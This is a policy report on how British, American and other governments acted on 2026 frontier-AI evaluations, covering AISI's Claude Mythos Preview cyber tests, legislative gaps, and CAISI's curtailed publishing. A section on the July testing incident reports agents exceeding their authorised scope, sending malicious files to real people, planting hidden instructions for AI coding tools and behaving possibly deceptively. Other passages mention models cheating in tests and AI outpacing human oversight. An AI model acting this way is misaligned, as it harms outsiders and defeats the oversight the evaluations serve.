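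In May 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer, according to The Star. Such links help AISI's findings reach the prime minister quickly, but they could also make it harder for AISI to say publicly that his policy is inadequate.

AISI's move gave it no power over developers. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, praised AISI for its technical skill but described it as disconnected from regulatory action. The group wanted a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

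### Mythos Preview and the warning to businesses

The government responded faster to AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than to any other AISI finding described here. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, AISI published its results on 13 April, and ministers wrote to British business leaders two days later.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a two-part evaluation. In the first part, Claude Mythos Preview attempted "capture the flag" hacking challenges and solved 73% of the expert-level ones, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model had solved any expert-level challenges before April 2025.

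The second part was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which Mythos Preview completed in three of its ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human professional about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming the attempts were independent.

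The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. AISI concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. Many real businesses have such systems.

Anthropic had limited the damage Mythos Preview could do before AISI published its results. When Anthropic announced the model, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. AISI may have influenced Anthropic's plans in private, but the order of events gives no evidence that the published results changed them.

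AISI's main contribution was to check a claim by Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to exaggerate. Epoch AI reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and its release caused no catastrophe. However, the absence of a catastrophe soon after a release is weak evidence that a model is harmless, since safeguards may have held or attackers may have needed more time.

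Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, wrote to businesses on 15 April. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), said that new models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. The head of the NCSC made a similar appeal in the Financial Times. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) connected the ministers' letter with AISI's results, though Anthropic's announcement alone might have prompted the letter. The letter was advice and imposed no obligations on businesses or Anthropic.

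Later that month Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work and that Britain would publish best practice in July on evaluating models, Reuters reported. So the evaluation also helped Britain's diplomacy.

AISI soon found that its estimates of progress were too low. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long a person would need, was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially outperformed even the faster trend, and a newer version of Mythos completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. AISI did not know whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

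### The agents that targeted real people

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber evaluation took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical report as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*.

AISI had run seven models through a total of 122 attempts at cyber challenges. In ten of those attempts (about 8%), it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI said it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Some of the activity had continued for days before that.

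AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools, and left behind accounts that later agents could use. AISI called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

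These figures don't show how often the models would behave this way for ordinary customers. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* points out that neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested. The 8% also combines seven models, most of which took no unsanctioned action, so it understates the rate for Mythos 5. But the incident does show that a capable agent may treat outsiders as part of its assigned challenge.

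It is unclear what Anthropic changed in Mythos 5 after analysing the incident. Explaining why a model misbehaved can help a developer train the next one, but does not show that the fault has been fixed.

The government's response to AISI's findings is hard to separate from its response to the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had caused in their own tests. In August, Narayan said the government would consider compulsory testing before release if existing arrangements failed, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*. The National Agentic Security Unit, announced in October, could respond faster than a general cyber agency, but the announcement did not require developers or evaluators to report incidents to it.

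### Why Labour's promised AI law did not arrive

The Labour government has not kept its 2024 manifesto pledge to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. Such rules could have given AISI a legal right to test models before release. Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Yet by September 2025 the government had not even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*.

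Public opinion does not explain the delay. City AM cited YouGov polling in which nearly four in five Britons supported an AI regulator and three-quarters wanted AISI to have statutory powers. However, people can support a policy in a survey without caring enough to change their vote.

One likely reason is that Starmer's government saw AI mainly as a source of growth. Kyle promised business leaders that Britain would be an attractive home for technology companies, and a new testing duty might have put some of them off. By March 2026 the government was also more concerned with building Britain's own AI capabilities than with preventing harm, as Hersey argued in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (2026). Fear of a dispute with Washington may also have contributed, since the law would have covered mostly American companies.

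Ministers also thought a law could wait. In March Narayan said that AISI needed no extra statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. The government's record contradicts him, since the manifesto promise had produced no bill in almost two years. A new regulator would also have to hire scarce specialists before it could do anything, and developers could release several more models in the meantime.

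In September, Burnham's government refused to support a private member's bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, though it was "exploring" narrower action on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Such bills, which individual MPs introduce, rarely become law without government support. Ministers also rejected a "kill switch" for shutting down AI models in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

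At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners usually enforce their rights by suing, and a developer can buy licences. Even if Narayan were right about training in Britain, his argument would not cover a model trained in the United States and sold in Britain. AISI's findings on Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all concerned models from American companies.

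### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for Growth*

In its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The government had not introduced such a law. The committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, had summoned AISI to give evidence in October, according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*.

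Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. MPs found that each company set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it. SCL, an association for technology law, lists the ten weaknesses that the committee identified:

1. No definitions of unacceptable harm or thresholds for risk.
2. No statutory power to access models.
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
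4. Too few controls on training, testing, internal use and containment.
5. No compulsory, independently checked safety assessment before a high-risk system goes into use.
6. No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses.
7. No power to restrict or stop unsafe development or release.
8. Weak safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed.
9. Inadequate rules on liability and compensation.
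10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

AISI's work partly fills the second and third gaps, but only while developers cooperate. It can do little about most of the others, however good its tests are. If AISI found a dangerous capability the day before a release, someone would still need the authority to delay the release.

The committee wants to give that authority to a regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. It could demand independent verification, pause high-risk training, block releases and suspend services.

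This separation would encourage developers to be candid with AISI. It would also avoid a conflict of interest, because AISI runs risky tests itself and could not credibly supervise them. The July incident exposed the kind of weakness in testing and containment that the committee wants a regulator to control. A regulator with statutory independence would be harder for a prime minister to influence than an institute in his own office.

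The separation also has drawbacks. The regulator would compete with AISI and the developers for scarce staff. If it relied on AISI's evidence instead, developers would soon realise that the regulator could penalise them for what they had candidly told AISI. Parliament could reduce that problem by requiring developers to disclose certain information to both bodies, so they could not avoid scrutiny by telling AISI less.

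The committee presents safety as good for the economy. Using OECD productivity estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it argues that safeguards would give small businesses the confidence to adopt AI. The £400 billion is an estimate of the gain from AI in general, not the gain from a safety law.

Governments normally have about two months to reply to a select committee, so no formal reply was due by early December. Burnham's later proposals address some of the committee's concerns, such as independent checks and incident reporting, but he did not commit to the bill or the regulator.

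### What AISI told Burnham

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Downing Street published the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (AI Security Institute, 2026) the next day.

Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable successor, which then develops the next one. They wrote that the prospect of this happening without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Using AI to build new models could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, according to a summary of the letter by the business magazine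 Inc. Russia.

Inc. Russia reports that AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. In August, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

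These figures show a rapid change in how the companies work, but they are weaker evidence of faster progress. Hours of agent work measure activity, and some of that work may be useless or need correction. The share of tasks led by a model depends on how the company divides its research into tasks and who decides which ones the model led. AISI acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' own assessments. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

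AISI's argument holds even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Outsiders might learn of the problem late, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

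AISI stated firmly that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work for much more capable systems. It is well placed to judge this because it regularly breaks the safeguards it tests. However, it was "highly uncertain" about the larger claim that AI could advance beyond human control. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

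Burnham read out AISI's statement of its uncertainty when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of Commons committee chairs. He was more definite in his prepared statement, where he said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The letter supports planning for a possible tipping point much better than it supports predicting one.

### Announcements and binding acts

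Burnham announced many measures on 30 November, but none created a legal duty for frontier developers. He set out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
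- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* also describes the other measures in this table.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham | Announced | Ministers, through the government's own procedures |
| Four guardrails | Principles for negotiation | Nobody |
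| "Manchester Compact" on AI | Planned for the G20 summit in November 2027 | Nobody until governments agree, and perhaps only politically after that |
| AISI's new standards | Drafts due before the G20 meeting in Miami | Companies that volunteer |
| Wider access to AISI's expertise | Offered to companies and other countries | Nobody |
| Investigation of the attack on the work and pensions ministry | Ordered | The officials responsible |
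| Review of every department's cyber defences | To be commissioned by the head of the civil service | Government departments |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, if passed |

The Cabinet committee could help with the fragmentation that followed the end of the science department, because the prime minister chairs it and can settle disputes between ministers. Its value will depend on how often it meets and what it decides.

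The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest of these measures to a binding law. It would require the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would increase fines for poor security. It addresses the damage that dangerous models might do, but would not require Anthropic or OpenAI to let AISI test those models. Its main duties would not cover government services, and ministers promised only an amendment committing them to review whether to include those services.

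AISI's standards could matter sooner than the G20 compact. According to Inc. Russia, they will cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Buyers and insurers can ask developers to meet voluntary standards, and Parliament could later make them compulsory. For now, developers can ignore them. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactics, argued that Britain should instead consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

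The compact would cover most frontier developers only if the United States agreed, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit in November 2027.

Funding is the most concrete support the government has provided. 10 Downing Street says the October Budget added £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's funding increase was settled before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it.

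### Did the letter or the cyberattack move Burnham?

Burnham was interested in AI safety before the letter and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, though both probably made him act faster. AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July, according to the Financial Times as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that he told the Commons in September that AI posed "risks to national security". MPs were then asking about Anthropic's failure to give AISI its latest model and about a warning from one of the company's researchers. At his party conference soon after, he promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency, so the core of his international plan was about two months old when AISI wrote to him.

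In late November, the NCSC said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and the Bank of England raised concerns about frontier models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). On 28 November, the work and pensions ministry disclosed that an attack had forced it to take services offline, and Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI's letter is dated 29 November, so it did not prompt those calls, although AISI had already briefed Burnham in person.

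The subject of his speech suggests that AISI influenced his argument more than the attack on a government department did. He spoke mainly about AI that improves itself without human control, which was the subject of the letter and has little to do with the attack. The attack better explains the reviews of cyber defences. It also gave him a current example of harm to people who use public services, which a forecast about 2027 could not provide.

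The commentator Tom Ough, quoted by The Week, thought it had taken both to get Burnham "truly exercised". Andrew McDonald of Politico also gave a less flattering explanation when he wrote that Downing Street felt it had to show a grip on the issue. AISI belongs to the prime minister's office, which published the letter on the day of his speech. The directors may have believed everything in the letter while also knowing that Burnham wanted support for an announcement.

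Burnham acted on the attack before investigators had established its cause. He said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities did not yet know who the attackers were. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. ITPro describes these as attacks reported to the NCSC, so part of the increase could reflect better detection or greater willingness to report.

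The attack led to firmer orders than the letter did. Burnham was responsible for government departments, so he could order reviews of them immediately. To make a developer follow AISI's advice, he would need the developer's consent or a new law.

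## What has the US government done with CAISI and its findings?

The Trump administration let CAISI continue testing frontier models in 2026 but told it to stop publishing reports on them. It also moved the main decisions about risky models to the White House and the national security agencies. CAISI's results have had little visible effect on those decisions. Much of this history comes from press reports that cite unnamed sources, as the table shows.

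| 2026 | What happened | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI's director, Collin Burns, left after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him | Officials confirmed the replacement; unnamed sources gave the reason |
| May | The Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements from its website | Press report; the department gave no explanation |
| June | Officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews | Unnamed sources |
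| July | Fall resigned after three months | Confirmed, but without a reason |
| Autumn | CAISI received a new name containing "Super Intelligence" | Official |
| October | The White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials | Unnamed officials |
| November | The Associated Press (AP) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

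### Two directors in three months

Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country to run CAISI, The Next Web reported. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with the company. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

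The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). This does not contradict the Post's account, since it leaves out why the department changed its mind.

A government has reason to worry that a director might favour a former employer, but Burns had given up his stock and could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic. The government was also willing to employ people from developers, since Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Other experts may hesitate to apply if past work for a developer that is out of favour can end an appointment.

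In May the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website on CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but two unnamed sources told Transformer in July that CAISI was continuing its tests and research as before.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. When he resigned on 20 July, NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head of CAISI while keeping his other job. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, later wrote that the White House had reportedly "ousted" both directors. The administration never explained Fall's departure, so the evidence that he was ousted is thin.

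CAISI had already lost influence by then. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI. A large part of CAISI's work is testing how well models can discover and exploit such flaws.

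The new name followed an order Trump signed in late September that told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order's explanation that the term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". For now, the order defines super intelligence as the same technologies that federal law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. The new wording therefore gave CAISI no new powers.

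### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary system for checking the hacking abilities of frontier models. It does not require a licence to release a model. An earlier draft reportedly proposed a review of 90 days, but the final order allows up to 30. The system has five steps:

1. **Agencies build a test.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified way to measure what models can do in cyberattacks.
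2. **They set a threshold.** A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. **The NSA applies the threshold.** Its director makes the final decision on whether a model is covered.
4. **The developer provides access.** The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days with a covered model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
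5. **The NSA controls the results.** Its director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

The order gives the trusted partners time to repair their systems before attackers can use the same model. That works only if developers take part and the government finishes its review quickly.

The classified tests cover cyber capabilities, so they would not by themselves show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. CAISI already studied both kinds of risk. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was doing. The newspaper described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

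CAISI kept part of its role. Transformer reported that it was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* still described it as having a role in the testing system. Neither account explains whether CAISI can overrule the NSA or publish a different conclusion.

Formally, the NSA has the stronger position. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the NSA chose a poor test, nobody outside the process could notice. The order also has no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to powerful models. That access is valuable, and companies that miss out cannot tell whether the government treated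 them fairly.

In early August a White House official said the government had completed the testing framework by the order's deadline and was discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The government had still not published the framework in September and does not appear to have done so since. The Federation's 9 October analysis still found no public definition of a covered model. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the government has examined, what standard it used, or whether a developer refused to take part.

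### Which reports stopped

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. CAISI could still evaluate models and share findings within the government. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, but did not directly address the pause.

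Congress had begun asking questions by 26 June, earlier than the August date AP gives. That day Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that public findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

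CAISI continued to publish on Chinese models. On 17 July it released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run (an "open-weight" model). CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier.

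Six days later CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests:

- **Writing attack code.** The model had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.
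- **Attacking a company network.** Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in AISI's 32-step simulation, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The two institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The report therefore gave American officials both some reassurance about China's progress and a reason for concern. Officials were already debating whether to restrict Chinese models before the report came out. According to SAN, earlier proposals, including one to bar Americans from using some companies' software without a licence, had failed because officials feared stifling innovation. The report could inform the debate, but there is no public sign that it settled anything.

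CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to press reports that Khanna (2026) cited in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. In his AI Action Plan, Trump had told CAISI to study those subjects and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked for an explanation by 1 September.

NIST announced that CAISI also published guidance in the autumn on preparing for incidents during model training and testing, so AP's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. But if CAISI publishes weaknesses only in Chinese models, American models will look better by comparison.

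### The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The best-documented test of CAISI's influence came in June, when the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban came within days of the models' release and led Anthropic to suspend both for everyone. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".

According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The results are not public, so it is unknown which abilities CAISI tested, whether it switched off the safeguards, or whether it found anything alarming.

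The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes the real process as a struggle for influence around the president. It names David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser; Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff; Bessent; several business leaders; and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico listed seven officials who took part in discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, but not Fall.

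Fall became more prominent after the first response. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he was behind talks with Anthropic's senior executives about restoring access. Meanwhile, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, kept pushing for terms friendlier to industry and closer to Sacks's views.

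Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns. That could mean Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and CAISI had checked them. The statement could also have been a convenient public reason for a decision that Bessent and Wiles had already pushed through. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is closer to the truth without the results or a list of what Anthropic changed.

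Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations "seem to have had little influence" on the outcome. The timing leaves some doubt, since an alarming result could have reached the White House just before it acted. But a test of a model's abilities would not obviously lead to a ban based on nationality, since an American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one. CAISI's expertise probably mattered more in the talks that ended the ban, because officials then needed someone who could discuss the technical details with Anthropic.

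CAISI also had a peripheral role in the government's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. This may understate CAISI's work, because a developer might leave out findings that the government considers sensitive. The lack of CAISI findings is still a poor sign, because the models were American and CAISI had testing agreements with both companies.

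### The case for secrecy

According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the officials who stopped CAISI's reports worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report could show criminals which model suits their purpose and which safeguards are weakest. It could also reveal the government's tests to developers. The NSA has another reason for secrecy, because it may use the same methods in its own operations that it uses to judge an attack.

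Budd accepted much of this argument. He wrote that the NSA's expertise was critical and that the government could not ignore the risk of foreign adversaries stealing American technology. He still wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and publish what they safely could.

CAISI's own reports suggest how much it might safely publish about American models. The Kimi K3 assessment gives average scores for the leading American models without explaining how to repeat their attacks. It also reported publicly that Kimi K3 would attempt cyberattacks, shortly before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. If that warning was safe to publish, a similar summary for an American model with working safeguards should usually be safe too. AISI had already published results for Mythos Preview in April, so withholding the American results would not have kept that model's abilities secret.

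Moonshot could not recall Kimi K3 once people had downloaded it, so an early warning helped defenders prepare. An American developer can still fix a model it controls, which can justify delaying some findings but not withholding them indefinitely.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. AISI's published reports disclosed a misconfigured router in one test and cheating by models in many others, so readers could discount those results. Similar faults in the NSA's classified tests could go unnoticed and lead the government to clear a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, but few have the technical staff to question the results, and they can't discuss them with most outside experts. Scientists without a security clearance can't repeat the tests.

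The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which the Defense Department would appoint outside research centres that it already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to check the standards and assessments. These centres have secure buildings and relevant experts, and because their outside work is restricted, they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which matters when the government has at most 30 days.

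The proposal would give the NSA independent critics without publishing any secrets. However, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose and pay those critics. They would be well protected from pressure by developers but less so from the government. Congress and the public would also need at least a summary of what the centres found.

### Two readings of White House control

The White House probably began helping to run CAISI well before AP's November report. A senior Commerce Department official told the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April to help manage CAISI. CNA, which relayed the story, also reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown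 that the move was needed.

In November, two former government officials told AP that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the AP report. The reports do not make clear whether all three officials moved or whether anyone put the arrangement in writing.

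Critics fear that the White House could alter or withhold CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. They have some grounds for concern, since Cairncross reportedly helped stop CAISI's public reports and Burns reportedly lost his job because of where he had worked. An informal reporting line would also make it harder for Congress to find out who had changed a conclusion. There is no public evidence so far that anyone has rewritten a CAISI finding, but this is only slightly reassuring because outsiders would struggle to detect changes to an unpublished report.

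Others told AP that working closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision supports the point about prominence, because officials close to the president shaped it and CAISI's director was not among them. CAISI's results may have more influence if Kratsios and Cairncross present them at meetings on such decisions.

The point about money is weaker, because Congress decides how much CAISI receives. The White House can ask for a larger budget, but it had already done so before the reported move. On 4 October Trump announced his newest AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. CAISI has no visible place in it, despite its closeness to the president. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* lists three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission,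 the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles.

The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar, so they could arrive in early 2027. It is supposed to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, all of which overlap with CAISI's work. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said it was still unclear whether Clayton would set safety standards or review advanced models.

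Britain's AISI is also close to its head of government, but it publishes many of its findings on American models, including results that embarrass developers, so others can compare its evidence with what ministers say. The White House's power to decide, case by case, what others learn from CAISI is a greater risk than where CAISI's staff work. CAISI could advise the White House and still publish on a fixed timetable and explain each delay in writing.

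### What the new Congress can change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January 2027 they can choose committee chairs, hold hearings and issue subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) without Trump's signature.

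In an August letter, Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI had lost its directors and stopped its reports, but as a member of the minority he could not force an answer. A Democratic committee chair could subpoena the instruction to stop publishing, the tests of Mythos 5 and any messages about changing a finding. The administration could refuse by citing executive privilege or national security. A court case might then outlast several generations of models, so a subpoena is more useful for explaining past decisions than for influencing new ones.

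Congress could also use its power over spending to increase CAISI's budget, or to require CAISI to publish summaries of its tests as a condition of the Commerce Department's funding. Trump could veto the whole spending bill, but he would then be rejecting money for programmes he wants, so he might accept the condition as part of a larger deal.

A separate law would be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. If everyone voted, that would require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A veto could block a law that made CAISI independent of the White House, replaced the June order or forced the government to publish its testing framework. H.R. 9363, the bill to establish CAISI in law, will lapse if it doesn't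 pass before the new Congress begins.

Some Republicans might support a modest measure. Budd wants CAISI to publish, and the House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously. In November, Republicans and Democrats in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, but it could help find the Republican votes that Democrats need.

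CAISI will have to compete for Congress's attention because Democrats have promised to investigate many other subjects, including Nvidia's chip sales to China, data centres and government surveillance. They have not settled who will lead their work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, did not rule out a special committee when asked in October, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work. Whoever leads that work could begin by calling Burns and Fall as witnesses. Fall could explain what CAISI had found in Mythos 5 before the ban and who had asked to see it.

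## What have the European Union and Australia done?

The European Union's legal power to test frontier models took effect in August 2026, but its only known enforcement since then has been asking developers for information. Australia had no such power when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026, and the government found out almost three months later. It now plans to make independent evaluation and incident reporting compulsory.

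### How the AI Act lets officials test a model
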